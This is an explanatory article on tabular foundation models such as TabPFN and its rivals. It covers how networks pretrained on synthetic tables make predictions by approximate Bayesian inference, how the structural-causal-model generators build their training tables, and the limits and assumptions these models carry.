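# Tabular foundation models trained on synthetic data: how TabPFN and its successors predict without task-specific training, and where they fail

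## Predicting from a table without training on it

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that predicts the missing entries in one column of a table. Its developers train it once, on a very large number of tables, most or all of them artificial. A user can then give it a new table, with the column filled in for some rows and blank for others, and it predicts the blanks without further training. The best-known family, TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network), first appeared in 2022. The company Prior Labs now develops it, and Google, Amazon, NVIDIA and LG have since released models of the same type.

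*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes tabular prediction as filling in a label column from the other columns, and mentions biomedical risk models, drug discovery and materials science as uses. Credit scoring is the same kind of task. For about twenty years, the best results came from gradient-boosted trees, which require fitting a new model to every table. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest tabular foundation models now perform well ahead of tuned trees on two broad benchmarks, with exceptions for very large tables and for rows from unfamiliar groups.

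### One table, two workflows

Suppose a clinic has records on 300 patients, with four measurements each and a note of whether a doctor found heart disease. A new patient arrives who has the measurements but no diagnosis yet. Some invented rows:

| Age | Blood pressure | Cholesterol | Resting pulse | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 118 | 180 | 62 | no |
| 63 | 150 | 262 | 80 | yes |
| 55 | 136 | 210 | 71 | no |
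| 58 | 148 | 241 | 77 | ? |

Each row is one patient. The four measurements are the features, and the diagnosis is the label. Predicting a label from a fixed set of classes, such as yes or no, is called classification. If the clinic wanted to predict a quantity, such as how many days a patient will spend in hospital, the problem would be regression.

An analyst using gradient-boosted trees first fits a model to the 300 diagnosed patients. A decision tree is a series of threshold questions (is the blood pressure above 140?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. The analyst also has to choose how deep the trees should be, how many to build and how strongly each one should correct the rest. This usually means hiding some of the labelled rows, fitting the trees with one combination of settings, scoring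 them on the hidden rows and trying again with another combination, which can take a while. In one of Qu and colleagues' comparisons, the conventional models went through 100 such trials per dataset. The finished model predicts heart disease from these four columns only, so the analyst would have to repeat the whole procedure for a table of loan applications.

With a tabular foundation model, the clinic doesn't train a model on its own data. It passes the 300 labelled rows (the context rows) and the new patient's measurements (the query row) to the network together, and the network outputs a probability of heart disease, such as 0.7. The same network can make predictions for a table of loans without retraining. Hollmann and colleagues report that, on classification, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of the strongest conventional methods tuned for four hours.

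Part of that saving is lost at prediction time. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out that the work moves from training to prediction, where each prediction is a calculation over the whole context and the computation required grows with the square of the number of context rows. Once fitted, the trees can make predictions without the 300 patient records, but the network needs the records, or a stored digest of them, every time. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, found this trade-off when forecasting companies' earnings changes. Google's TabFM was more accurate than the tree-based models in the test, but several of those predicted faster.

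### What the network does with the rows

The network is a transformer, the architecture that also underlies large language models. A transformer performs a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its characteristic operation is attention, in which the calculation for one item draws on other items to varying degrees, depending on their content. These items are fragments of text in a language model and cells or whole rows in a tabular model, so the calculation for the new patient can draw most heavily on the earlier patients whose measurements matter most for the comparison. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it does not change the weights.

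Pretraining sets the network's weights. A program generates an artificial table and hides the labels of some rows. The network predicts the hidden labels from the remaining rows, and the training software compares the predictions with the true labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The process repeats with a new table that has different columns and a different rule connecting them. The largest NVIDIA model trained on about 138 million tables, each newly generated, judging by the training schedule that Qu and colleagues published. One full training run took about 11,600 GPU hours.

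Under this training regime, a model lowers its error by learning a general procedure for working out, from labelled rows, how the label depends on the features. Memorising a table doesn't help, because no table is repeated. Hollmann and colleagues therefore describe TabPFN as a learning algorithm that is "itself learned". Using such a procedure is called in-context learning, a term from work on language models. It means that examples in the input change the output while the weights stay fixed.

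The program that generates the tables randomly chooses which columns influence which others, through what sort of function, and with how much noise. These choices define a probability distribution over the ways a table could be generated. This distribution is called the prior, the Bayesian term for what one assumes before looking at the data. A network trained on tables drawn from the prior is called a prior-data fitted network. Its forward pass approximates the answer that Bayesian reasoning would give from that prior and the labelled rows.

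People wrote the boosting algorithm by hand, and an analyst adapts it to each table. For a tabular foundation model, people write the prior instead, and training turns it into an algorithm. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* that part of the burden shifts from tuning on each dataset to choosing the pretraining tasks, the architecture and how to adapt the model at deployment. The clinic no longer has to choose a tree depth, but it now relies on its patients resembling something the prior could have produced, and it has no setting to adjust if they don't.

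### Why "zero-shot" is a loose name

Developers often call these predictions zero-shot, as *TabFM* (Kong et al., 2026) does, meaning that the model's weights are not updated on the new table. The name can mislead because, for language models, the number of shots is the number of worked examples in the prompt. By that count, the clinic is asking for a 300-shot prediction.

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, and a typical tabular foundation model still needs them. If no doctor had yet diagnosed anyone, the model couldn't predict heart disease, because there is no way to tell from four columns of unlabelled numbers which of them go with the disease. The method saves the clinic an afternoon of tuning, but the clinic still has to pay for diagnosing 300 people.

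Some models are not zero-shot even in the loose sense. Tao and colleagues recommend fine-tuning eight copies of Mitra-v2 (continuing their training on the user's own table) and combining their answers, which they acknowledge takes far longer than a forward pass. Even "a single forward pass" is usually a simplification. By default, TabPFN-3.5 averages eight passes over differently arranged versions of the table, and the largest NVIDIA model averages sixteen.

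### Why the training tables are artificial

Real tables are plentiful, like the web text used to train language models, but they are much harder to learn from jointly. The word "fever" means roughly the same thing in a million documents, while the third column of a table may hold cholesterol in one file, a loan amount in the next and a sensor voltage in another. A 1 may stand for "yes", "female" or "one previous default". *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difference from text and images, because each table organises its own mix of variables under its own schema. A network can't assume that the third column matters in a new table because it mattered in an earlier one, but it can reuse a method for finding out which column matters. Synthetic columns may be as good as real ones for learning that method.

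Synthetic data also has practical advantages. A generator can produce as many tables as developers need, with the properties they want, such as many missing values or sixty thousand rows. Many of the most useful real tables, such as medical records and bank transactions, are confidential, while synthetic records don't describe real people. This privacy advantage applies only to pretraining, though. The clinic still has to give its own 300 records to the network, which means sending them to another company if the network runs on that company's servers.

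Training on synthetic data also makes results easier to trust. A model trained on information about the past may "forecast" past events from memory. Huang gives this risk as a reason to use tabular foundation models in accounting research, because a network trained only on synthetic tables cannot have memorised real firms' later earnings. The same reasoning applies to public benchmark datasets, which could otherwise have been in the training data.

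Developers who train a model on synthetic tables give up the information in column names. A cardiologist would expect cholesterol to matter before seeing any data, but a network trained on unnamed columns can't draw on that knowledge. With 300 patients, the data may make up for this, though with 20 it may well not. A few models, including ConTextTab, do use column names, and Tao and colleagues note that these models were trained on real data, where the names mean something.

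### From a thousand rows to a million

Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks in 2022, and TabPFN followed that year. The first version could only classify and handled about a thousand rows of clean numerical data. Version 2, published in *Nature* in January 2025, added support for regression, categorical columns, missing values and outliers. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), the Prior Labs team describes version 2 as the first tabular foundation model to outperform tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Later releases have mostly raised the limit on table size. The figures below come from *TabPFN-3* and its successor, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

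| Release | Date | Rows | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million (classification), 11 million (regression) |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million, 10 million |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 2025–26 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million, 13 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 at full length | 53 million, 58 million |
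| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million, one model for both |

Prior Labs described TabPFN-3's size limits as the range in which its tests showed leading accuracy, so the model may still run on larger tables. The feature limit fell as the number of rows rose, from 20,000 features at 1,000 rows to 2,000 at 100,000 rows and 200 at a million rows. The company states that TabPFN-3.5 can take a million rows and 6,000 features at once.

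Version 2 accepted ten times as many rows as version 1 with less than half the parameters, so the early growth in table size did not come from bigger networks. The networks did not grow until 2026, and 220 million parameters is still small next to a large language model.

Anyone may download and test TabPFN-3.5, but the licence on the weights forbids commercial or production use without a separate agreement. The restriction also covers using the model's outputs in a company's internal decisions. Prior Labs sells access to two stronger variants, Plus and Thinking, but does not disclose how they work.

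### The rivals

TabICLv2 (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, February 2026) is an open model with a new table generator, and much later work builds on it. Amazon's Mitra-v2 (September 2026) has about 77 million parameters and learned from a mixture of causal and tree-based generators. Google's TabFM (June 2026) also learned only from synthetic tables. Its size is unclear, since Kong and colleagues give 400 million parameters and Tao and colleagues give 1.6 billion, which may be the figure for an earlier release. EXAONE Tabular, from LG AI Research (August 2026), has somewhere between 20 and 60 million. Kumo Tabular, which NVIDIA (2026) announced on 29 September, comes in sizes of 27, 61 and 214 million parameters, with open weights and training code. Causilo, from Nums AI (September 2026), is roughly the size of TabICL but uses more of its computation to relate columns to one another. Unlike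 the other developers, Junwei Ma and colleagues (2025) pretrained their model, TabDPT, on real tables. A faster version, TabDPT-Turbo, appeared in August 2026.

The Beijing company Bairong released TabAbax at the end of October 2026. The same month, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, presented a model from Carnegie Mellon and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Each of its artificial contexts mixes rows from several related environments. LimiX-2 and Xiaomi-TabLDM also date from 2026.

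These models come from different companies, but they are not fully independent of one another. Jingang Qu is the first author of both the TabICLv2 and Kumo Tabular papers, and the Kumo generator builds on TabICLv2's. TabAbax is a modification of TabICLv2. Prior Labs took the row-compression design of TabPFN-3 from the TabICL line and names the TabICLv2 prior as an inspiration for TabPFN-3.5's. If the TabICLv2 prior leaves out some feature of real data, several of the leading models could easily have the same gap, and their agreement on a prediction would be weaker evidence than it looks.

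## How training on simulated tables approximates Bayesian prediction

A prior-data fitted network is pretrained only to predict hidden labels in artificial tables, but its developers describe its output as approximate Bayesian inference. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021), which introduced these networks, explains the connection. The argument works for any prior from which a computer can draw samples.

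### The training loop

A process is a complete recipe for producing rows. It might specify how to draw a patient's age, how blood pressure depends on age, how much noise to add and which combinations count as heart disease. One round of pretraining goes like this:

1. Draw a process at random from the prior.
2. Run the process to produce a table, say 150 rows with every label filled in.
3. Split the rows into context rows, which keep their labels, and query rows, whose labels the program hides from the network.
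4. Run the network on the context rows and the features of the query rows. For each query row, it outputs a probability for every class.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label, summed over the query rows. A probability of 0.9 for the true label costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.
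6. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 1.

In practice, each round uses a batch of tables. The split between context and query rows varies from round to round so that one network learns to handle contexts of different sizes. Müller and colleagues kept the total number of rows fixed and drew the number of context rows at random. They drew large contexts more often because these leave few query rows to learn from.

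### Three positives out of four

Suppose a table has no features, only four labels, three of which are positive. The observed share of positives is 0.75, but the Bayesian probability that a fifth row is positive also depends on which rates of positives were plausible beforehand.

A process in this example is just a number, the positive rate r. Take first a prior under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A rate r produces three positives and a negative with probability proportional to r³(1 − r), so Bayesian reasoning weights each rate by that amount and averages:

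∫ r · r³(1 − r) dr ÷ ∫ r³(1 − r) dr = (1/30) ÷ (1/20) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

A different prior might allow only two rates, 0.1 and 0.9, each with probability one half. The observed data have probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 under the higher rate and 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 under the lower one, so the higher rate is now 81 times as probable as the lower. The prediction is (81/82) × 0.9 + (1/82) × 0.1, or about 0.89.

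Both calculations use the same four rows, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.89 comes entirely from the prior. More rows would not necessarily remove it. If the true rate were 0.75, the first prediction would approach 0.75 as rows accumulated, but the second would approach 0.9, the closest rate its prior contains.

With features, the same calculation becomes

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

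where D stands for the context rows, x for the features of the query row, y for its label and φ for a process. The first factor under the integral is the probability of the label if φ produced the table. The second is the posterior, meaning the probability of φ given the context rows. By Bayes' theorem it is proportional to p(D | φ) p(φ), the probability of the rows under φ times the prior probability of φ. The result on the left is the posterior predictive distribution. An ordinary fitted model commits to one φ, whereas this formula averages over all of them. (For many tabular priors the query's own features shift the weights too, as Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues show in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026).)

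### Why the loss leads to the Bayesian answer

Suppose the training program draws a million tables from the uniform prior, each with five rows and no features, and hides the fifth label in each. About 200,000 of these tables will have three positives among the first four rows, because every count from zero to four is equally likely under this prior. The tables in this group come from many different rates, but mostly from high ones, because low rates seldom produce three positives. The rates appear in the proportions that Bayes' theorem gives, and the fifth label is positive in about two thirds of the group.

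The order of the rows doesn't affect the network's output, so it has to give the same prediction for all of these tables. Its average loss is 0.637 if it predicts 2/3, 0.654 if it predicts 0.75 (the observed share), and 0.813 if it predicts 0.89. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards 2/3.

The general case takes a few more lines. Fix a context and a query row, and write p(y) for the frequency of label y among all simulated tables that match them. This frequency is the posterior predictive probability. Write q(y) for the network's output. The average loss is then

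−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the label, which no change to the weights can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution for every context and query that the prior can produce. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent that distribution, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. It also doesn't constrain the output for tables that the prior could never produce.

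Müller and colleagues note that because every training table is new, a lower training loss always means a closer match to the exact posterior predictive distribution. Researchers can also use the loss to rank two methods by how closely they match this distribution, even if nobody can compute it, because the entropy term is the same for both.

Training weights the processes implicitly, because some of them produce a given table more often than others. The loop never calculates p(φ | D), and the program never passes the network the identity of the process it drew. Conventional methods have to do the weighting explicitly. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves through the possible processes and spends more time at the probable ones, and variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Both need a formula for how probable the data are under a candidate process.

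Such a formula can't be worked out in practice for the generators behind current tabular models. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues list the obstacles in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026). Many variables in the process that generates a table never appear in it, so the formula would have to sum over all the values they might have taken. TabICLv2's generator discards tables that fail a test of predictability, and the formula would have to account for this filtering. The causal graph can have from 2 to 32 nodes, and the number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of nodes. Drawing a table from the generator, by contrast, only requires running it.

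### Paying for inference once

Conventional Bayesian software starts from scratch with every dataset. Zhang, Tan and colleagues explain in *TabPFN* (2025) that MCMC and variational inference approximate a function that turns a query row into a prediction with the dataset held fixed, whereas a prior-data fitted network approximates a function of both the query row and the dataset. This is usually called amortised inference. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes it as moving the computation needed for learning from test time to a single pretraining phase, which then serves any number of inference tasks.

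Pretraining TabPFN v2 took two weeks on eight consumer GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU hours, according to *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. The pretrained model then took an average of 4.8 seconds on a new regression table. If the alternative is four hours of tuning per table, pretraining took about as many hours as tuning for 670 tables. The comparison is rough because the tuning ran on CPUs, but 670 tables is a small number for software downloaded more than three million times by May 2026.

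Amortisation also has disadvantages. An analyst using MCMC can quickly rerun an analysis with a different prior, whereas changing TabPFN's prior means repeating the pretraining. A single network also has to handle every kind of table the prior can produce, and it trains mostly on the common ones, so its approximation may be poorer for tables that are rare under the prior.

### Predicting a quantity

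When the label is a quantity, such as days in hospital, the posterior predictive distribution is a curve over all possible values, but a network can only output a finite list of numbers. Müller and colleagues divided the range of values into bins and had the network output a probability for each bin, which turns regression into classification with many classes. The density inside a bin is its probability divided by its width, so a bin from 10 to 14 days with probability 0.2 has a density of 0.05 per day. The loss is the negative logarithm of the density at the true value, so the argument about the lowest loss still applies, up to the resolution of the bins.

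They chose the bin edges from a large sample of simulated labels so that each bin held an equal share of the labels, which makes the bins narrower where labels are common. For labels without an upper or lower limit, they replaced the outermost bars with halves of a bell curve. They also proved that, with suitable bins, such a bar chart can come arbitrarily close to any distribution with a reasonably smooth density that is positive everywhere.

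A bar chart can show several peaks, unlike a single predicted number or a bell curve. If similar patients go home after either two days or ten, a prediction of six days would be wrong for all of them. TabPFN v2 still outputs this type of distribution. Its developers tested it on the double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two slits forms a pattern of bright and dark bands. Given the positions of 1,000 photons, the model reproduced the bands in 1.2 seconds. CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree method, needed a separate model for each of many quantiles, took 169 seconds with default settings and reproduced the bands less accurately.

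Other models predict the quantiles directly. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts TabPFN's bins with the quantiles of TabICL, which is trained on the pinball loss. This loss penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally, so it is lowest on average at the chosen quantile rather than the median. The TabICL version that Hülskamp and colleagues tested outputs 999 quantiles, from the value that should exceed 0.1% of labels to the one that should exceed 99.9%.

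A network can also predict a posterior for part of the process that generated the data, but only if its developers trained it to do so. Ecologists, for example, use the isotopes in an animal's tissue to estimate the share of each food in its diet, which no column of the data records. In *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026), a network trained on simulated datasets predicts a posterior for these shares. Its output has 1,000 bins, half of them evenly spaced and half spaced to give finer resolution near 0 and 1.

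### How close trained networks come

The loss argument applies to an ideal network, so Müller and colleagues first tested a real network on a problem with a known answer. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs, and a formula called the kernel determines how similar. When the kernel is fixed, the posterior predictive distribution can be calculated exactly. Müller and colleagues drew inputs at random from a unit cube, generated outputs from the process and trained a network with the usual loop. For each dataset size, they compared the network's loss with the loss of the exact method on 1,000 new datasets.

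With one feature, the network's means and 95% intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. With several features and up to 2,000 rows, its loss came very close to that of the exact method, which has the lowest loss any predictor can achieve. Training on more tables brought it even closer.

In the next experiment, the kernel's settings were random as well, which is more realistic but rules out an exact answer. The network had a lower loss than both standard approximations. It was more than 200 times faster than the first, which uses only the most probable settings, and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than the second, a widely used MCMC method called NUTS. With Bayesian neural networks, where the prior consists of networks with random weights, it matched the performance of NUTS and ran 10,000 times faster. These ratios exclude pretraining time, and NUTS ran on a CPU while the network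 ran on a GPU, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

The accuracy results are less conclusive for the harder priors. If the MCMC reference does worse than the network, it can't be used to measure how far the network is from the exact answer. Hülskamp and colleagues raise this objection and add that the code released with the 2021 paper covers only some of the experiments and contains inconsistencies. They therefore ran a new test with a much stronger reference. They used either realistic features from the TabICL generator or simple Gaussian ones, and generated the labels with a random neural network small enough to keep MCMC feasible. They varied the context from 4 to 4,096 rows and ran 24 chains for every test table, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps.

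This time MCMC did only slightly better than the network. Most of the remaining error came from a small share of the query rows, near the boundary between the classes. With 1,024 or more context rows, a tenth of the query rows accounted for over 80% of the total divergence. The network diverged from the pooled MCMC answer 1.7 times as much as a single chain did at 64 context rows and 5.5 times as much at 4,096, where its predictions were also less confident than they should have been. The gap also widened when the researchers stretched the features to between 1.5 and 3 times their normal spread. The correct Bayesian answer was still well defined for these inputs, but they were rare in training.

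*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close match in a related estimation problem, with priors simple enough for an exact calculation. For the priors behind commercial models, no reference answer exists, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. One check is to train several networks on the same prior from different random starting points, since they would agree if they had all reached the posterior predictive distribution. Hülskamp and colleagues found that pairs of small TabICLv2 networks predicted different classes for 7.6% of rows in real benchmark tables, even after the most varied pretraining they tried. Disagreement on simulated tables also levelled off. Agreement would not have proved that the networks had reached this distribution, since they could share an error.

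The 2021 paper also included an early test on 20 public datasets of real tables, each reduced to a two-class problem with 30 labelled rows. Müller and colleagues compared eight methods, including two of their own networks, one trained on a Gaussian-process prior and the other on a prior over neural networks of varying size and shape. The second network had the best average rank (2.8), ahead of tuned XGBoost (3.4) and the first network (3.8). Its probabilities were also more reliable, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.025, against 0.067 for the first network. With 30 rows per table, much of a prediction depends on the prior, as in the example with four rows, so a gap between the two networks is unsurprising. The team had chosen the settings of both priors by their results on six other real datasets, so real data did play a small part.

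### A working version in a few minutes

TabPFN's official code runs to more than 10,000 lines, but Pfefferle, Hog and colleagues wrote a teaching version of the core method in under 500, described in *nanoTabPFN* (2025). They trained it on 80,000 synthetic tables, each with 150 rows, five features and two classes. After a minute of training on one consumer GPU, it outperformed nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a random forest, all with default settings, on a set of small real tables. That minute excludes the time spent generating the tables and searching through 200 configurations to find this one, and the comparison left out gradient-boosted trees. After a few more seconds, the small network also outperformed TabPFN v2 with its preprocessing and averaging switched off, probably because the synthetic tables were so similar in size to the test tables.

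Philipp Singer's tutorial for Prior Labs adapts nanoTabPFN and adds the prior, so a reader can generate the tables and train the model on a laptop. Each artificial table has 50 rows and three features drawn from a normal distribution. A neural network with random depth, width and weights turns each row's features into a single number, then the program adds noise and divides the results into two or three classes. Training uses 50 tables per step and 100,000 in total, and takes about four minutes on an Apple M4 Max chip.

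Singer tests the network on four real datasets, using half of each as context. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which for two classes is the chance that the model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. Before training, the network scores no better than chance. After five of the 80 training epochs, it typically scores above 0.9 on three classic datasets of iris flowers, wines and breast tumours, and it ends up matching or beating logistic regression. The tumour data have 30 features, although the training tables had at most three.

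The fourth dataset describes 1,055 molecules by 41 chemical measurements, and the task is to predict whether each molecule biodegrades easily. Logistic regression does much better than the network here. Many of the measurements are skewed counts and some are irrelevant, and the context has about ten times as many rows as a training table, so the prior gives almost no probability to tables of this kind. Singer suggests changing the prior, for instance by varying the number of features and adding irrelevant columns. Training for longer doesn't help, since the network's score on the molecules rises early in training and then drifts down, even as its loss on the synthetic tables keeps improving. That loss measures only how close the network is to the Bayesian answer under its own prior, which fits these molecules poorly.

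## How the synthetic tables are generated

Singer's teaching prior fits in a few lines of code, but its tables are unlike most real ones. The features have nothing to do with one another, and the program always computes the label from them. In a clinic's records, blood pressure tends to rise with age, and a column filled in after the diagnosis may be a consequence of the disease. The TabPFN and TabICL generators imitate such dependencies with structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM is a directed graph without cycles. An arrow from age to blood pressure means that age helps to determine blood pressure, and age is then a parent of blood pressure. Each variable follows a rule

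zᵢ = fᵢ(parents of zᵢ, εᵢ)

where fᵢ is a fixed function and εᵢ is random noise. A variable without parents is a root, and its value is pure noise.

### One table from start to finish

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* gives the fullest published account of a TabPFN generator, the one for version 2. The generator first draws the size of the table. Each table has up to 2,048 context rows, plus 128 query rows, and between 1 and 160 features, and narrow tables are much more common than wide ones. The total must stay below 75,000 cells, so a table with 160 features has fewer than 470 rows. The generator also draws the settings for the later steps, such as the number of variables in the graph.

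Next it builds the graph by adding variables one at a time and linking them to earlier ones, so that a few variables have many links and most have very few. Sometimes it puts several unconnected graphs side by side. A feature from one graph then doesn't help the network predict a label from another, like an irrelevant column in a real table.

The structure of these graphs is somewhat uncertain. In the TabICLv2 paper, Qu and colleagues say that the method can produce only trees, which have at most one route between any two variables. Age could then affect heart disease directly or through blood pressure, but not both. The TabPFN paper mentions a setting that makes the graphs denser, which seems to conflict with that claim. Prior Labs has not released the generator's code, so outsiders can't easily check.

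Once the graph is ready, the program starts each row by drawing fresh noise for the roots from a normal or uniform distribution. It then works through the graph from parents to children, computing each variable from its parents. The functions on the arrows include small neural networks with a random activation (a simple nonlinear function, such as a sine, a step or a logarithm) and random decision trees. The program also adds normally distributed noise at every arrow. All rows of a table share the same graph and functions but have different noise.

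The program represents each variable as a list of several numbers, which it can convert into a category. To create a variable with five categories, it picks five random points and assigns each row to the point nearest that row's list. The index of that point can appear in the table as the category. The program also gives each category a second random point and uses that point's numbers to calculate variables further along the graph.

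The program then picks some variables at random as features and one as the label. The label may be a cause of some features, an effect of others and unrelated to the rest. The variables it doesn't pick stay hidden, although they still influence the ones in the table.

Finally, the program makes the table messier. It may stretch and squeeze a column's values (warping), group a column's continuous values into a few bins, or delete values at random.

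### Four variables by hand

Take a graph with four variables and three arrows: Z1 → Z2, Z1 → Z3 and Z3 → Z4. Z1 is the only root. Suppose the program draws these functions:

- Z2 = 2 × Z1 + noise
- Z3 = 1 if Z1 is positive and −1 otherwise, + noise
- Z4 = 2 × Z3 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, + noise

For row 1, the program draws Z1 = 1.2 and noise values of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. This gives Z2 = 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1, then Z3 = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and finally Z4 = 2.2 + 0.2 = 2.4. Three more rows with new noise might look like this:

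| Row | Z1 | Z2 | Z3 | Z4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −2.7 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The program now chooses Z2 and Z4 as features A and B and Z3 as the label. Z1 stays hidden.

The program then has to convert the label into a class. One method, from the original TabPFN paper by Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), is to use randomly chosen values from the column as thresholds. If the program picks −0.6, rows 1 and 3 are above it and get class 1, and rows 2 and 4 get class 0. The same method with thresholds 0.1 and 1.3 sorts feature B into three bins, numbered 0 to 2.

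For feature A, the program uses the Kumaraswamy warp. It rescales the column to run from 0 to 1 and replaces each value x with 1 − (1 − xᵃ)ᵇ, where a and b are random. With a = 2 and b = 1 this is simply x², so row 3, which lies 65% of the way up the range, ends up at 0.42. Last, the program deletes one value and hides the label of row 4, which serves as the query row:

| Row | Feature A | Feature B | Label |
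|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | missing | 0 | ? (true label: 0) |

The network receives only this last table. The table does not include the graph or show that feature B is an effect of the label and that feature A only shares a cause with it. Feature A is still useful for prediction, because high values of the shared cause, Z1, tend to raise both A and the label. The best guess for row 4 is class 0, since the only context row with a 0 in feature B belongs to that class.

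### Which functions connect the variables

Generators differ most in the functions they put on the arrows. For TabPFN v1, the program chose with equal probability between an SCM and a Bayesian neural network (one with random weights). To build an SCM, the program also started with a neural network, but it deleted some connections at random and treated each remaining neuron as a variable, so the features and label could come from anywhere in the network. In tables from the Bayesian neural network, the features were always the inputs and the label was always the output, as in Singer's prior. All neurons in an SCM used the same activation function, one of only four. The resulting relationships were mostly smooth. A small comparison in the 2022 paper suggests that SCMs alone would have worked about as well as the mixture.

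Tabular data often contain abrupt thresholds, such as an age limit for a benefit, and tree-based methods handle these well. *TabICL* (2025) therefore uses a prior with 70% neural SCMs and 30% tree-based ones. To create the tree functions, the program draws random numbers as targets, fits XGBoost to predict them from the parents' values, and uses the fitted model's predictions as the children's values. Although the targets contain no pattern to learn, the fitted trees still divide the parents' values into regions with different outputs. *TabICL* also makes the neural SCMs more varied by adding 15 activation functions and others drawn at random from Gaussian processes.

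*MITRA* (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) also combines SCMs with trees, but its tree-based tables have no causal graph. The program fits a decision tree, a random forest or another ensemble to artificial data. It then draws new features from a simple distribution, such as independent normal variables, and uses the fitted model to generate the labels. The trees' thresholds affect only the labels, whereas in TabICL's tree-based SCMs they also affect how the features depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues included the tree generators partly because a network trained only on SCM tables predicted some tree-generated tables poorly. According to Kobialka and colleagues, Mitra-v2 adds a hybrid SCM to the mixture.

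In all of these priors except the hybrid, a table is either neural or tree-based. Real tables may well contain both kinds of relationship, for example if cholesterol rises smoothly with age but a prescription depends on a cut-off. TabICLv2 can reproduce this because it mixes functions inside a single SCM. Qu and colleagues use eight types:

- neural networks
- tree ensembles
- assignment to the nearest of several random points
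- Gaussian-process functions
- linear functions
- quadratic functions
- functions with plateaus
- products of other functions

If a variable has several parents, the program either feeds them all into one function or applies a separate function to each and combines the results by taking their sum, product, maximum or smooth maximum. A new graph sampler also removes the restriction to trees.

If a generator draws each variable's function independently, most large tables contain a similar mix of functions, and tables with only linear relationships are rare. The generator in the Kumo Tabular paper avoids this by drawing new function probabilities for each table, so some tables rely on a few functions and others use many. TabICLv2 already did something similar for numerical settings, such as the number of categories in a column. In some real datasets, many categorical columns have the same number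 of categories, which independent draws would seldom produce.

TabICLv2's generator also has a different source of noise. Each feature includes only some of the numbers that make up its variable, and the hidden numbers make the label look partly random. The generator adds no Gaussian noise to the variables. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) uses the same graph sampler with 12 classes of functions, but restores the Gaussian noise.

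*TabPFN-3* lists changes to nearly every part of the generator, including new graph samplers, new rules for combining parent nodes, and a more flexible treatment of categorical variables. Spatial functions imitate tables with coordinates, such as house prices by longitude and latitude, or with grids of sensors. Labels can have as many as 160 classes, up from 10. Better oscillating functions address a weakness of TabPFN-2.5. The training tables totaled more than eight trillion tokens, the units in which developers count training data.

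### What the generator takes for granted

If all training tables have some property in common, the trained network has had no practice with tables that lack it. The property then acts as an assumption about the user's data, even if nobody chose it deliberately. The main assumptions come from identifiable steps of the generator:

| Assumption | Step that creates it | Later priors that relax it |
|---|---|---|
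| The order of the rows carries no information | Drawing new noise for each row from the same distributions, with the graph and functions fixed | TabPFN-3, with temporal tables |
| One process produces the context and query rows | Splitting a single table into context and query rows | TabPFN-3, with shifted tasks; TabPFN-3.5, with grouped tasks |
| Relationships tend to be simple and never run in a circle | Sampling the graph | TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, with more varied graphs |
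| Noise has one of a few shapes | Filling the roots and adding noise at the arrows | TabICLv2, with noise from hidden numbers |
| Tables stay below a certain size | Drawing the number of rows, features and classes | Most new releases, with higher limits |

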